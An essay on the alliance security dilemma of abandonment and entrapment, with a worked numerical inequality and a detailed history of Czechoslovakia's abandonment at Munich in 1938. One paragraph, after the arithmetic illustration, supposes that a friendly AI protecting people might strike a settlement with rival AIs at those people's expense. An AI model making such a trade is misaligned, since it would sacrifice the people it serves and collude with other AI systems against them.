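# Relying on a powerful protector and the risk of being abandoned: small states, great powers and AI systems

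## Protection by a stronger ally and its two dangers

A state too weak to defend itself against a powerful neighbour often accepts the protection of a great power. South Korea and most European members of NATO rely on the United States in this way. Such protection can give a small state far more security than its own army could, but it also makes the state's survival depend on another government's decision. No court can compel that government to fight, and it will decide during a crisis, with its own soldiers and perhaps its own cities at risk.

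The patron in such a relationship is the stronger party, which has promised to protect a weaker one or which others expect to do so. The client is the party that relies on it. Abandonment is a patron's failure to give the support its client expected. It ranges from silence in a crisis to, at worst, a settlement over the client's head, in which the patron and a rival bargain over the client's interests without its consent, as Britain and France did with Germany over Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938. Entrapment happens when an ally draws a state into a conflict over interests the state does not share, or shares only in part.

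Clients as well as patrons have reason to fear entrapment, which means being drawn into an ally's war. People usually picture a great power having to finish a fight that a reckless small ally started. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) describes the client's fear in Japan, which worried in the late 1950s that the American bases on its soil would pull it into a war between the United States and the Soviet Union or China. Japan's security treaty gave it no way to influence what the Americans did.

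Writers define abandonment differently. Rubin (2026), in *High, Dry and Allied*, includes desertion in peacetime as well as in war, so a patron can abandon a client before anyone has attacked it and without breaking a treaty. This broader definition matters for small states because they often lose their protection in negotiations, before a treaty's promise to fight applies.

### Supporting an ally or holding back

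The political scientist Glenn Snyder explained how the two dangers are connected in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). He expanded the theory into a book, *Alliance Politics* (1997), using twenty-two episodes of bargaining between European allies from 1879 to 1914. He credited the terms "abandonment" and "entrapment" to an earlier book by Michael Mandelbaum. The article's title refers to an older idea called the security dilemma, in which a state that arms only for defence cannot prove this to its neighbours, so they arm too, and all of them end up poorer and no safer.

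Snyder began with why states ally at all. He imagined several states of roughly equal strength. None is aggressive, but none can be sure of the others, and wars move too fast for states to form alliances after the fighting begins (he thought this had been true since about 1870). They could all do without alliances, but each fears that the others will combine and leave it isolated, so each looks for partners and opposing blocs form. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player protects itself and all end up worse off than if they had held back. Snyder conceded that weaker states have different motives for allying, such as needing help against a large and hostile neighbor.

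Members of an existing alliance must decide how firmly to commit themselves and how far to back each other in each dispute. They face the alliance security dilemma because steps that reduce the risk of abandonment tend to raise the risk of entrapment, and vice versa.

Suppose a client is in a border dispute with a stronger neighbour. If the patron promises full support, the client has less reason to compromise. It may refuse terms it would otherwise have accepted, or provoke the neighbour, and the patron may then face a war it would never have chosen. If the patron instead tries to restrain the client by hinting that help may not come, it may avoid the war, but the client now doubts its protector and has a motive to look for another one, or to make its own peace with the neighbour while it still can. Snyder saw a parallel between restraining an ally by threatening not to use force on its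 behalf and deterring an adversary by threatening to use force against it.

The client faces the same choice. It can prove its loyalty by backing the patron in every dispute, but then the patron's enemies become its own. If it keeps its distance, it gives the patron a reason to question the purpose of the alliance.

Researchers disagree about how much of this happens in practice, particularly the emboldening of clients. Economists would describe the mechanism as moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks because someone else will bear part of the loss. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2014), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, accept that alliances have this effect but argue that it can make the client safer. An aggressor may decide against starting a crisis because the target, backed by an ally's resources, has become more willing to fight.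 On this view, the patron wants some emboldening because it helps deter attacks.

In practice, patrons have also had less to fear than the theory might suggest. The American research organisation RAND, in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, reports that scholars have found no case in which an American commitment encouraged an ally to take risks and the United States then went to war for that ally. Allies did help to draw the United States into the Korean and Vietnam wars, the war in Libya and two confrontations over Taiwan that stopped short of war, but through its concern for its reputation or its readiness to treat their interests as its own.

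A client should take only limited comfort from the rarity of entrapment, which may be rare partly because patrons guard against it well. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* lists the tools they use: loopholes in treaties, restrictions on military aid and the ability to walk away. A patron that wanted to abandon its client could use all of these tools too.

### What makes each fear stronger

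Dependence is the most obvious factor. A state that cannot survive without its ally will accept a good deal of entrapment to avoid abandonment, especially if it has no other protector to turn to. Snyder distinguished two forms of dependence, which he thought tended to run in opposite directions. A client depends directly on its patron because it needs the patron's army. A patron depends indirectly on its client when it has a strategic interest in keeping the client's territory and resources out of a rival's hands. Before 1914 Germany could defend itself against Russia without Austrian help, but perhaps not against a Russia that had already conquered Austria. During the Cold War the United States did not need Belgian or Danish soldiers to defend American territory, but it had a large interest in keeping western Europe out of Soviet hands. Such an interest is often a client's best security,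 because it gives the patron a reason to fight that does not rest on goodwill.

The balance of dependence also decides who makes the concessions in an alliance. Snyder noticed that in the years before the First World War, France strengthened its tie with Russia by increasing its own commitment, but strengthened its tie with Britain by getting the British to commit further. France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, while Britain was the more dependent partner in its relationship with France.

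A vague promise leaves the client unsure of the patron's support and gives the patron leverage over it, but a firm and explicit one is more convincing to the adversary. One text has to serve both purposes, so states draft alliance treaties carefully. Even NATO's Article 5, probably the best-known defence promise, requires each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary". A guarantee, meaning a public promise to defend another state's independence or borders, is one of the more explicit kinds of commitment. Britain gave one to Poland in March 1939.

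A vague promise of protection may increase risk for the patron as well as the client, so patrons may not always prefer one. In *Absolute Alliances*, Rapp-Hooper (2015) studied nuclear guarantees, in which one side provides the protection and the treaty leaves unclear what that protection consists of. Clients under these arrangements are prone to acute fears of abandonment, as Snyder's theory would predict. Her case studies also suggest, less expectedly, that the patron's risk of entrapment rises. When a client that cannot credibly defend itself is in a crisis, nobody knows what the promise was worth, and the patron is inclined to intervene to make that clear. One of her cases is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when China shelled the islands of Quemoy and Matsu. The United States had kept its commitment vague so that Taiwan's government could not drag it into a war, but The Strategist treats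 the crisis as evidence that this ambiguity achieved little.

Allies can also oppose the same state for different reasons. If a patron and its client are in the same dispute with that state, both have a stake in the client's war and neither has much to fear from the other. The danger arises when one of them cares about a province, a strait or a regime that matters little to its partner. Armenia faced this problem in 2020. It belonged to a collective defence organisation with Russia and four other states, but none of them gave it military help when it fought Azerbaijan. Russia said the treaty covered Armenian territory, whereas the fighting was in Nagorno-Karabakh. Rubin adds that the strategic interests of all five "undoubtedly favoured nonsupport".

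Past conduct affects both fears. A client whose patron stood by it in the last crisis has less reason to fear abandonment in the next, but it can also become dangerously confident. There is some evidence that people draw such inferences. In a survey of South Korean citizens for Leppo's doctoral dissertation, unreliable alliance partners reduced respondents' trust in the agreement and their desire for military integration with the ally. Patrons also look for signs of what a client will do. *Fighting to Be Friends*, a formal study of how alliances begin, shows that a would-be ally can reassure a doubtful patron by how it bargains with third parties, because its bargaining reveals whether it wants the same things as the patron.

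Peh and colleagues make a good case that a client may fear both abandonment and entrapment more than its patron fears either, since the client lacks the means to prevent them or to escape afterwards. They therefore find it misleading to say, as is usual, that clients fear abandonment and patrons fear entrapment. A patron's fear of entrapment seems large mainly because it has so little fear of abandonment to compare it with. Their evidence comes from three crises over North Korea's nuclear programme, in 1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18, when South Korea had to discourage the United States from starting a war on the Korean peninsula without giving it reason to doubt the alliance.

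### The adversary at the table

While managing each other, allies must also each choose between firmness and conciliation toward the adversary. Snyder argued that the right choice depends on what the adversary wants, which neither ally can observe. Firmness stops an expansionist state, while conciliation may persuade it to push harder. But if the adversary is defensive, firmness frightens it into arming further and conciliation calms it.

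How the patron treats an adversary also affects its alliance with the client. Firmness reassures the client and may make it more stubborn. Conciliation restrains the client but can also lead it to suspect that the patron will give up the client's land in exchange for better relations with the adversary. Even if the patron opens talks only to avoid war, the client has grounds for alarm.

Snyder's main historical illustration is the decade before the First World War. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, understood that the tightening bond between Britain, France and Russia was making Germany feel encircled. He could do little about it, because he feared losing his partners if he seriously tried to conciliate Germany. In July 1914 he wanted to restrain his allies without alienating them and to deter Germany without provoking it, so his messages had to be ambiguous. His plain warning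 that Britain could not stay neutral came too late to affect German decisions. Historians disagree about whether a clear stand in either direction would have prevented the war. Snyder judged that such a mixed policy offers the chance of a better result than a consistent one but also risks a worse one.

Snyder thought the dilemma was more severe with several great powers than with two. When there are several, an ally can credibly threaten to change sides, and its departure might tip the balance of power, so governments have to accommodate partners whose policies they dislike. When there are only two, as in the Cold War, neither side can make a strong threat to leave. Western Europe had nowhere else to go, and the United States could not let it fall to the Soviet Union. Snyder argued that NATO's members quarrelled so persistently because doing so carried little risk of breaking the alliance.

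He also pointed out that two superpowers find it easier to conciliate each other because they have little fear of losing allies. This implies that a patron that need not worry about its client leaving is also freer to bargain over it. Western Europe's strategic value protected it, but a client of small value in a two-power world would have had neither that protection nor the ability to threaten to leave. Clients may be worse off still where there is only one great power, since it needs allies less and can choose among them. Rubin describes how Donald Trump's return to the presidency in 2025 revived the fear of abandonment in Europe, given his earlier suggestions that the United States might not defend allies who missed their defence spending targets.

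### A simple illustration

A small piece of arithmetic makes the patron's choice easier to follow. It is an illustration only, with invented numbers, and it leaves out a great deal. A rival demands something that belongs to the client. The patron can stand firm, which here means war, or it can make a deal at the client's expense. It stands firm if

pV − C > G − R

On the left, p is the chance that the defence succeeds, V is what the client is worth to the patron and C is what the patron loses in the war. On the right, G is what the rival offers for a deal and R is what the patron loses by breaking its promise, such as the trust of its other allies.

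If V is 10, p is 0.5, C is 8, G is 2 and R is 3, standing firm is worth 5 − 8 = −3 and the deal is worth 2 − 3 = −1. The deal is the smaller loss, so the patron takes it and abandons its client. A large enough change in any one of three quantities reverses the choice.

| Numbers | Stand firm (pV − C) | Make the deal (G − R) | Patron's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | −3 | −1 | Sells the client |
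| R rises from 3 to 6 | −3 | −4 | Stands firm |
| p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0 | −1 | Stands firm |
| V rises from 10 to 16 | 0 | −1 | Stands firm |

The tipping points are R = 5, p = 0.7 and V = 14. Several of Snyder's determinants correspond to these variables. Strategic interest is part of V, an explicit public promise raises R, and a client's ability to put up a serious fight raises p.

The rival's offer matters little. If G is zero in the starting case, the deal is worth −3 to the patron, the same as fighting, so any offer above zero makes the deal better. This patron gives up the client mainly to avoid a war in which it would lose 8 for an even chance of keeping something worth 10.

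The alliance security dilemma also appears in these numbers. When R goes from 3 to 6, the client is safer because the patron will now fight, but the patron ends up with −3 where it could have had −1. The promise leaves it 2 worse off, so it would make such a promise willingly only if it expected the promise to prevent the crisis or make the rival back down. With the starting values, standing firm is the better choice if there is at least about a 16 percent chance that the rival gives way at the first sign of firmness and the patron keeps the client without a war. But a rival who knows those values also knows that the patron would rather sell than fight, and so has little reason to give way. The patron needs a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it, and an R above 5 provides one.

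The same problem could arise between people and AI systems. If people relied for their safety on one powerful AI system that had to deal with others about as powerful, the people would be the client. Their patron would be a friendly AI, meaning one whose aims include the interests of the people it serves. The powers it bargained with would include rival AIs, whose aims conflict with its own or with those of its people. Friendliness alone would not settle whether the AI would abandon its people, because the patron in the example also valued its client, at 10, and still traded it away. A friendly AI that also cared about other things, and that expected a conflict with its rivals to be ruinous, might find a settlement at people's expense less bad than conflict. The AI form of the small state's problem is whether it would accept such a settlement, and whether people could make arrangements beforehand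 to prevent it.

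## The view that patrons trade clients away: Czechoslovakia in 1938

People who distrust patrons think a patron will give up its client in a settlement with a rival once the rival offers enough. On this view, a patron values its client for what the client adds to the patron's own safety, such as soldiers, bases, or land that would otherwise strengthen a rival. That value may be large, but it is limited, so a rival who can offer more will get the client. The rival can offer a bribe, or it can threaten war and then offer peace.

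The argument applies even to patrons that are not callous. A government answers to its own citizens, and it would fail them if it sacrificed their lives for a country that mattered little to their safety. It may also take its promises seriously, but a big enough threat outweighs the harm of breaking them. If this is right, clients should expect their patrons to trade them away before the fighting starts, while the patrons can still get something in return. They should also expect pressure to agree to the trade, since a client that has consented can hardly accuse its patron of breaking a promise.

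Czechoslovakia in 1938 is the best case for this view, though not necessarily a typical one. It was a democracy with a modern army, a major arms industry and treaties with France and the Soviet Union. That September, under pressure from France and Britain, it agreed to give Germany its fortified borderlands, and six months later it ceased to exist.

### What the treaties promised

Czechoslovakia was formed in October 1918 as Austria-Hungary collapsed, and it bordered both Germany and a resentful Hungary. In 1923 Edvard Beneš, who was foreign minister until he became president in 1935, began looking for a great power to protect the country against Germany. He would have preferred a joint guarantee from Britain and France, but only France was willing to commit, according to Vondracek's *The Foreign Policy of Czechoslovakia 1918-1935* (1937).

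France and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty of alliance on 25 January 1924, but no article plainly obliged either country to fight. They agreed to cooperate on foreign questions that threatened their security or the postwar order, and to decide together what to do when their common interests were in danger. They also opposed a union of Austria with Germany and the return of the old dynasties in Hungary and Germany. The French general staff had wanted a military convention, but Beneš refused it. Marshal Foch conceded that Beneš was right, because a convention would almost certainly have provoked an opposing alliance.

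The duty to fight came with a second treaty, signed at Locarno on 16 October 1925. At Locarno Germany accepted its western borders but offered its eastern neighbours only arbitration treaties, so France gave Czechoslovakia and Poland separate guarantees. Under the French–Czechoslovak text, in the League of Nations' *Treaty Series* (1926), if Germany broke its Locarno undertakings and also made "an unprovoked recourse to arms", each country would give the other "immediate aid and assistance" under the League Covenant's article on aggressors. The duty also applied if the League's Council could not agree on a dispute and one of the two countries then suffered an unprovoked attack.

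Britain's foreign secretary at the time, Austen Chamberlain, expected this protection to weaken and was content with that. He encouraged France to grow friendlier with Germany and loosen its ties in the east. Engelsberg Ideas' *Locarno* says he expected Poland and Czechoslovakia to see then that France was less reliable than they had hoped, and to come to terms with Germany over their borders. His half-brother Neville was prime minister in 1938.

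The Soviet Union added its own promise on 16 May 1935, two weeks after signing a similar pact with France. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia would help each other at once against an unprovoked attack by a European state, but a protocol limited this to cases in which France also helped the victim. The condition protected Czechoslovakia from entrapment, because it would not have to fight for the Soviet Union unless France did. It also released the Soviet Union if France refused to help. Telford Taylor's *Munich*, a history of the crisis, notes that it was also unclear whether the Soviet duty would begin immediately or only after the League's Council had declared that there had been aggression.

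Britain had made no specific promise to defend Czechoslovakia. In March 1938 Neville Chamberlain reminded Parliament that Britain might have to use force under its commitments to France, Belgium, Portugal, Iraq and Egypt. The commitment to France applied only to an unprovoked attack, and would not clearly have covered France if French troops had marched into Germany to help Czechoslovakia.

| Power | What it owed Czechoslovakia | What had to happen first |
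|---|---|---|
| France (1924) | Agreement on joint measures | A threat to common interests |
| France (1925) | Immediate aid and assistance | An unprovoked armed attack by Germany |
| Soviet Union (1935) | Immediate assistance | An unprovoked attack by a European state, and French aid to the victim |
| Britain | Only its general duties as a League member | A breach of the League's Covenant |

The promises to fight applied only after an attack. If Germany could get what it wanted by negotiation, they would never come into force.

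### Prague relied on Paris, and Paris on London

Beneš relied on Czechoslovakia's strategic importance as well as its treaties. He told parliamentary committees in November 1935 that the country's position was dangerous because it mattered so much to everyone else. He called Czechoslovakia "the key to the whole post-War structure of Central Europe" and concluded that in any danger the vital interests of France, the Soviet Union, Britain and others would be on its side. He therefore agreed with the pessimists that patrons protect clients out of self-interest, but he thought his own country was too valuable to trade away.

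France, with about a hundred divisions, would have done most of the fighting on the western side, but its leaders would not go to war with Germany unless Britain joined them. Britain cared about Czechoslovakia chiefly because of France. It could not let Germany defeat the French, so a French war over Czechoslovakia would probably have become a British one. Because the French promise to Czechoslovakia could entrap Britain in a war, Britain made sure that France never had to keep it. This helps explain why, as Taylor observes, Britain involved itself more deeply than France in settling a dispute in which it had no treaty obligation.

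Britain also left France unsure of its support. On 17 March 1938, days after Germany annexed Austria, an MP asked Chamberlain how he had answered France's message that it would stand by its treaty with Czechoslovakia. "No reply was required," he said, according to Hansard (1938), the official record of Parliament. In May Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, warned Germany of serious consequences if it attacked Czechoslovakia, but he told the French privately that he could not promise help if they attacked Germany to save the country. An article in The Spectator (1949) described this private message as secret pressure on France.

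Czechoslovakia's alliances with France and the Soviet Union protected it less than two independent guarantees would have, because the Soviet Union had promised to help only if France did. France's willingness to act depended on Britain, so British doubts weakened both commitments. Britain's decision therefore mattered most, although Britain had the weakest obligation to Czechoslovakia of the three.

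### March to August 1938

After Germany annexed Austria, Chamberlain asked the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the British armed forces, to assess two possible commitments. According to the online archive History Commons, the first was to join France, Czechoslovakia and some or all of five other countries in resisting a German attack by force. The second was to promise to support France if France had to honour its treaty. Chamberlain did not include the Soviet Union among the possible partners, and he did not ask how strong Germany would be if it acquired Czechoslovakia and Britain had to fight it later.

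The Chiefs reported on 21 March that Britain and its possible allies could not stop Germany from overrunning Bohemia and defeating the Czechoslovak army. Chamberlain had already written to his sister the day before that "nothing that France or we could do could possibly save Czechoslovakia", and that he had therefore given up any idea of a guarantee to it, or to France in connection with it (quoted in Murray 2014). On 24 March he told the House of Commons that there would be no new commitment, but that a war might well spread beyond the countries with legal obligations. Like Grey in 1914, he was trying to deter Germany without encouraging France.

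The dispute concerned the Sudeten Germans, about three million German speakers who lived mainly along Czechoslovakia's borders. Konrad Henlein's party had won about two-thirds of the German vote in 1935. In April 1938 the party demanded full autonomy, compensation for damages since 1918 and changes in the country's foreign policy. Hitler had told Henlein to keep asking for more than the government could grant, so its concessions could not end the dispute.

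In May, reports of German troop movements led Czechoslovakia to mobilise part of its army. The reports were exaggerated, but when no attack came, Germany looked as if it had backed down. On 30 May Hitler signed a directive stating his "unalterable decision to smash Czechoslovakia by military action in the near future". The Nuremberg judgment, which PHDN reproduces, quotes the directive.

William Bullitt, the American ambassador in Paris, was looking for a way to "let the French out of their moral commitment". In a letter of 20 May, he suggested that President Roosevelt call a conference of Britain, France, Germany and Italy, without Czechoslovakia. The conference would probably recommend a plebiscite, and if the Czechs refused to hold one, France could consider itself released. Bullitt expected people to accuse the president of "selling out a small nation", but thought this was worth accepting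 to avoid a European war. His letter had no visible effect, but the Munich conference four months later had the same four members and served the same purpose for France.

In August Britain sent Lord Runciman, a former cabinet minister, to Prague as a mediator. He and the two western governments pressed Beneš for concessions, and early in September Beneš offered Henlein's party nearly everything it had asked for in April. The party's leaders used a scuffle with the police as a reason to suspend the talks.

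### September 1938

Hitler demanded self-determination for the Sudeten Germans in a speech on 12 September. The next day the French premier, Édouard Daladier, tried to telephone Chamberlain to suggest that Britain and France invite Hitler to a conference, with France representing the Czechs. A British official blocked the call, and in any case Chamberlain had decided to see Hitler himself. According to Taylor, Chamberlain planned to find out Hitler's terms for peace, get the French to agree to them, and then join the French in imposing them on Czechoslovakia.

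On 15 September, at his mountain retreat in Berchtesgaden, Hitler demanded Czechoslovakia's mainly German districts. Three days later in London, Daladier agreed to the transfer but insisted that Britain join in guaranteeing what was left of the country. The British and French governments sent their proposals to Prague on 19 September. Czechoslovakia was to hand over the districts where more than half the people were German. Britain would then take part in an international guarantee of the new borders, and this guarantee would replace Czechoslovakia's existing military treaties with its allies.

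The Czechoslovak government refused on the evening of 20 September and asked for arbitration under its Locarno treaty with Germany. France's 1925 guarantee covered a breach of that treaty. At about two in the morning on 21 September, the British and French ministers in Prague, Basil Newton and Victor de Lacroix, brought Beneš their governments' answer. If Czechoslovakia refused and war followed, it would bear the responsibility, and neither France nor Britain would join in.

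Georges Bonnet, the French foreign minister, later claimed that the Czechoslovak prime minister, Milan Hodža, had asked for such a statement the evening before because his government needed an excuse to give way. Even if Hodža did ask, that hardly clears the French, because an ally that meant to fight could not have supplied the statement. The Czechoslovak government accepted the proposals that afternoon, and crowds in Prague brought the government down the next day.

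Chamberlain flew back to Germany on 22 September, believing he had obtained what Hitler wanted, and met him at Godesberg. Hitler told him it was no longer enough and demanded that by 1 October German troops occupy areas marked on a map, with plebiscites in others. On 23 September Britain and France withdrew their advice against mobilisation, and Czechoslovakia called up its whole army. It rejected the Godesberg terms on 25 September. France sent reservists to its border fortifications, and Britain mobilised its navy and dug trenches in Hyde Park. Sir Horace Wilson, Chamberlain's closest adviser, told Hitler on 27 September that Britain would support France if France went to war under its treaty.

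For a few days, then, the western powers seemed ready to fight. The view that patrons only compare values does not easily explain this, because Britain and France had already given up the land and were now quarrelling over how fast and by what procedure Germany would get it. Part of the explanation is that they cared about appearances. A transfer by agreement could pass for a just settlement, but an occupation on a week's notice was plainly a surrender to force and would have damaged their reputation with everyone who relied on them. Taylor writes that Chamberlain did not mind whether the Sudeten Germans were in Germany or outside it, according to their wishes, but "cared greatly about the appearance of things".

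On 28 September Chamberlain wrote to Hitler that he could get "all essentials without war and without delay". He offered to discuss the transfer in Berlin with Hitler and Czechoslovak representatives, and with France and Italy if Hitler wished. He also asked Mussolini to intervene. Hitler then invited Britain, France and Italy to Munich, but not Czechoslovakia. Chamberlain accepted to cheers in the House of Commons, without mentioning Czechoslovakia's exclusion. Jan Masaryk, the Czechoslovak minister in London, said afterwards that he hoped this did not mean "they are going to cut us up and sell us out". Officials told him the public would not tolerate losing the conference over Czech representation. Beneš asked that the four powers decide nothing without hearing his country, and Chamberlain replied he would "bear this point in mind".

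The conference opened on 29 September. Two Czechoslovak envoys, Vojtěch Mastný and Hubert Masařík, waited in a Munich hotel under police guard. After the signing, in the early hours of 30 September, Chamberlain and Daladier handed them the text of the agreement and a map, and a French official told them that nobody expected a reply.

The agreement (text in German History in Documents and Images) begins by describing the cession as already agreed "in principle", referring to the consent Britain and France had obtained from Czechoslovakia on 21 September. German troops would move in by stages between 1 and 10 October, and the Czechoslovaks had to leave existing installations undamaged. An international commission, on which Czechoslovakia did have a member, was to settle the final borders and organise plebiscites by the end of November, but it never held any plebiscites.

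Beneš's government accepted the same day. France never had to decide whether to keep its 1925 promise, because Germany had not attacked. This was abandonment in Rubin's broad sense, though it happened before the war and arguably did not breach the treaty.

### The losses and the new guarantee

The territory contained most of Czechoslovakia's frontier fortifications, which Ragsdale, in *Soviets and Munich Crisis*, describes as the most formidable barrier to Hitler's planned takeover of eastern Europe. By his count, 3.5 million Sudeten Germans passed to Germany, though other counts are nearer three million. Several hundred thousand Czechs lived in the same districts. The country also lost most of its brown coal and much of its chemical, glass and textile industry. Poland and Hungary took more territory that autumn, and by November Czechoslovakia had lost about a third of its people.

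In return, Britain and France offered Czechoslovakia an international guarantee of its new borders against unprovoked aggression, which an annex to the Munich Agreement confirmed. Germany and Italy would add their own guarantees once Czechoslovakia had settled the Polish and Hungarian claims. On 4 October Sir Thomas Inskip, the British minister for the coordination of defence, told the House of Commons that the guarantee was not technically in force without a formal treaty. But he said the government felt "under a moral obligation" to treat it as if it were, and would take "all steps in their power" to preserve the country if it were attacked.

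Nobody drew up the guarantee treaty. In November 1938 the British suggested to the French that the guarantee should operate only if three of the four Munich powers agreed, which would have let Germany and Italy block it together. In February 1939 Britain and France asked Germany what it intended to do about its own guarantee, and Germany declined to give one.

On 14 March 1939 the Slovak parliament declared independence under German pressure. That night Hitler summoned Emil Hácha, who had succeeded Beneš as president, and threatened to bomb Prague unless he signed away what remained of the country. German troops occupied the Czech lands on 15 March. Chamberlain reminded the House of Commons of Inskip's statement and said that it had "remained the position until yesterday" (Hansard, 1939). He argued that Britain was no longer obliged to guarantee the state's borders because the Slovak declaration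 had broken it up from within. Britain and France protested but took no military action.

Britain's failure to defend the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939 is stronger evidence for the pessimistic view than Munich. In September 1938 the patrons could at least claim that they were giving up a disputed region to save the rest of the country. By March the rest was at stake, and Britain had acknowledged a duty to protect it. But because of the Munich agreement, Czechoslovakia had lost its fortifications and could contribute far less to anyone's defence, so its patrons had less reason to defend it. The shock changed British policy within weeks, when Britain guaranteed Poland's independence.

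### Why London and Paris did it

The reasons the leaders gave deserve fair consideration, though some are better supported by evidence than others. What they wrote and said privately before the crisis is more reliable than their later speeches defending their actions.

French leaders voiced their fear of entrapment early and in private. In May 1938 Bonnet told Bullitt, with great emotion, that declaring war on Germany to protect Czechoslovakia would mean "the defeat and dismemberment of France". Daladier was less sure. He worried that breaking its pledge would stain France's honour, but also that keeping it would sacrifice young Frenchmen and leave Paris in ruins because of, in Taylor's paraphrase, "those obstinate Czechs". France had lost enormous numbers of men in a war that had ended only twenty years earlier.

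Britain's military weakness was another reason. It also faced a possible war with Japan, which had been fighting in China since 1937 and threatened British possessions such as Hong Kong. Chamberlain feared a war on two fronts that would draw warships to the Far East, according to the British government historians' *What's the context* (2013). The Chiefs of Staff strengthened this fear with their gloomy forecasts, although Murray suspects they exaggerated to get more money for defence.

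Chamberlain also appealed to public opinion. He told the House of Commons after Munich that he had received more than 20,000 letters and telegrams, and that the writers did not think the Sudeten question was worth a war. He said a threat to fight Germany over it would have had "no support from the people of this country", according to the text on the website Beers and Politics. He admitted he had read only a tiny fraction of the letters, and people who write to thank a prime minister for peace are not a fair sample. But many people were relieved. Crowds cheered him in Downing Street, and in Paris the Socialist leader Léon Blum wrote that breaking off negotiations would have been a crime against humanity.

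Many people also thought the Sudeten Germans had a case. In 1918 Czech troops had occupied German districts whose inhabitants did not want to join the new state, and the peace settlement left those districts in Czechoslovakia despite its stated principle of self-determination. After Munich one writer argued that Czechoslovakia had been "a dangerous makeshift which urgently needed revision". A reader dismissed this argument in a letter to The Spectator (1938) as special pleading for surrender to force.

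The Sudeten Germans' grievance was genuine, but Hitler's directive of 30 May shows that resolving it would not have satisfied him. The Allied leaders had not seen the directive, but they had other grounds for suspicion. The Spectator's 1949 article doubts that the British government was ever deceived about Henlein's connection with Berlin. Believing in the Sudeten claim was at least convenient, because it let Britain and France see the transfer as correcting an injustice, which made it easier to demand Czechoslovakia's consent.

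British officials also hoped that settling the Czech question might be a first step toward an understanding with Germany, American diplomats in London reported in a 1938 telegram published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. At Munich, Hitler gave up any claim to the rest of Czechoslovakia, and Chamberlain came home with a joint declaration that Britain and Germany wished never to go to war with each other again.

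### Whether Czechoslovakia could have fought

Czechoslovakia had mobilised more than a million men, and some of its generals urged Beneš to fight. But its military plans had never assumed a war without allies. Time's *Czechoslovakia Soup Temperature* reported that General Ludvík Krejčí, the chief of the general staff, had warned early in 1938 that the army must be ready to hold out alone "for the first few days" against a surprise attack. After that he counted on France and the Soviet Union.

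Murray considers the Czechoslovak position strategically hopeless but much better than Poland's a year later. Mountains surrounded the country and its military equipment was modern, while Germany had barely enough divisions for the campaign and could leave only a handful facing France. But the annexation of Austria had exposed the southern border, where the fortifications were weak, and more than a fifth of the population was German. Poland and Hungary also wanted territory. Murray thinks the Poles would have attacked Germany if Britain and France had fought, but would otherwise have seized part of Czechoslovakia.

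Beneš decided that a war without France and Britain would destroy his nation, and he expected a wider war soon in which it might recover its territory. Czechoslovakia could probably have slowed a German conquest and inflicted heavy losses, but it is much harder to see how it could have won alone. Ragsdale estimates that Czechoslovakia, France and the Soviet Union together had forces six or seven times as large as Germany's, but that total consists largely of armies that might not have come.

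The Soviet Union's role is the least certain part of the crisis. When Beneš asked on 19 September whether it would help Czechoslovakia if France did, the Soviet government said yes. It called up reservists in its western districts and warned Poland against invading Czechoslovakia. Some historians think these steps show that it was preparing to act, while others think it could safely promise help because France was unlikely to provide any.

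Whatever the Soviet Union intended, it had no border with Czechoslovakia, so its troops would have needed to cross Romania or Poland, which was hostile. In 1935 Romania and its allies had denied reports of an agreement to let Soviet troops through, and Vondracek, writing before the crisis, thought Soviet help might amount to little more than encouragement. Aircraft could have arrived sooner than ground troops. A serious French offensive would have given the Soviet army more time to arrive, so the outcome again depended on France.

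### Who gained from the extra year

Britain and France went to war with Germany in September 1939 anyway, so historians have asked whether they would have done better to fight in 1938. Some defenders of Munich say it bought time. On 20 September 1938, General Hastings Ismay, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, argued for delay because Britain could catch up, or nearly catch up, with Germany in air defence, even if Germany kept its lead in bombers. That would substantially reduce Germany's only chance of a quick victory and help deter it from trying. If war had to come, he thought it would be better "in say 6-12 months' time" (The National Archives, *Conclusion of Note from General Ismay to the British Cabinet*). He accepted that absorbing Czechoslovakia would probably enable Germany to field stronger armies against France.

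The argument has some force. In September 1938 most British fighter squadrons still flew biplanes, and the radar chain was far from complete. By 1940 Britain had the modern fighters and radar coverage it used to win the Battle of Britain. It also went to war in 1939 with a more united public and with the support of Canada, Australia and South Africa, which had been very reluctant to fight a year earlier.

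Murray argues that Germany gained more. It had three armoured divisions with light tanks in 1938, six a year later, and ten by the invasion of France in May 1940, three of them with Czech tanks. Captured Czech weapons also equipped four infantry divisions and all the Waffen SS divisions in that invasion, and the Škoda works made arms for Germany until 1945. In 1938 the German air force could fly only about half of its combat aircraft at once, and it could not have bombed Britain effectively from bases in Germany. The economy was also in trouble. Oil stocks were almost gone, and in January 1939 Hitler had to cut the armed forces' steel by 30 percent and their aluminium by 47 percent.

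Murray also disputes that Britain used the time well. The government extended its fighter contracts from two years to three but did not raise the rate of production. Until late February 1939, Chamberlain resisted a larger budget for the army, which could send only two under-equipped divisions to the continent. Even the Chiefs of Staff had become more hopeful by 23 September 1938. They wrote of their "confidence as to the ultimate outcome", though they did not expect quick results.

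Murray's case is much the stronger one on land forces and economic strength. The balance in the air is harder to judge, because Britain's defences improved greatly after Munich, but its leaders in 1938 overestimated what German bombers could do. Murray does not claim that the German economy would have collapsed or that France would have advanced far, so the likely alternative to Munich was a long war that Germany was less able to sustain than in 1939, during which it might still have occupied Czechoslovakia. Fighting in 1938 could have been better for the patrons without saving their client in the short run.

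Winston Churchill thought war could have been avoided. In a speech on 5 October 1938, he said that a joint pledge by Britain, France and other powers after the seizure of Austria would have prevented the disaster (International Churchill Society, 1938). Hitler's words in May make that doubtful, though he postponed his attack in late September when Britain and France mobilised and Mussolini asked him to wait. Nobody made an early, firm pledge, so we cannot tell from the record whether one would have worked.

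### What decided the outcome

In the earlier inequality, a patron stands firm if pV − C > G − R. The offer, G, was small in 1938. Hitler made promises that required no sacrifice from him, and he soon broke them. Like the patron in the earlier example, Britain and France gave up their client mainly to avoid C, the losses from a war that they expected to be like the First World War, but with heavy bombing of cities.

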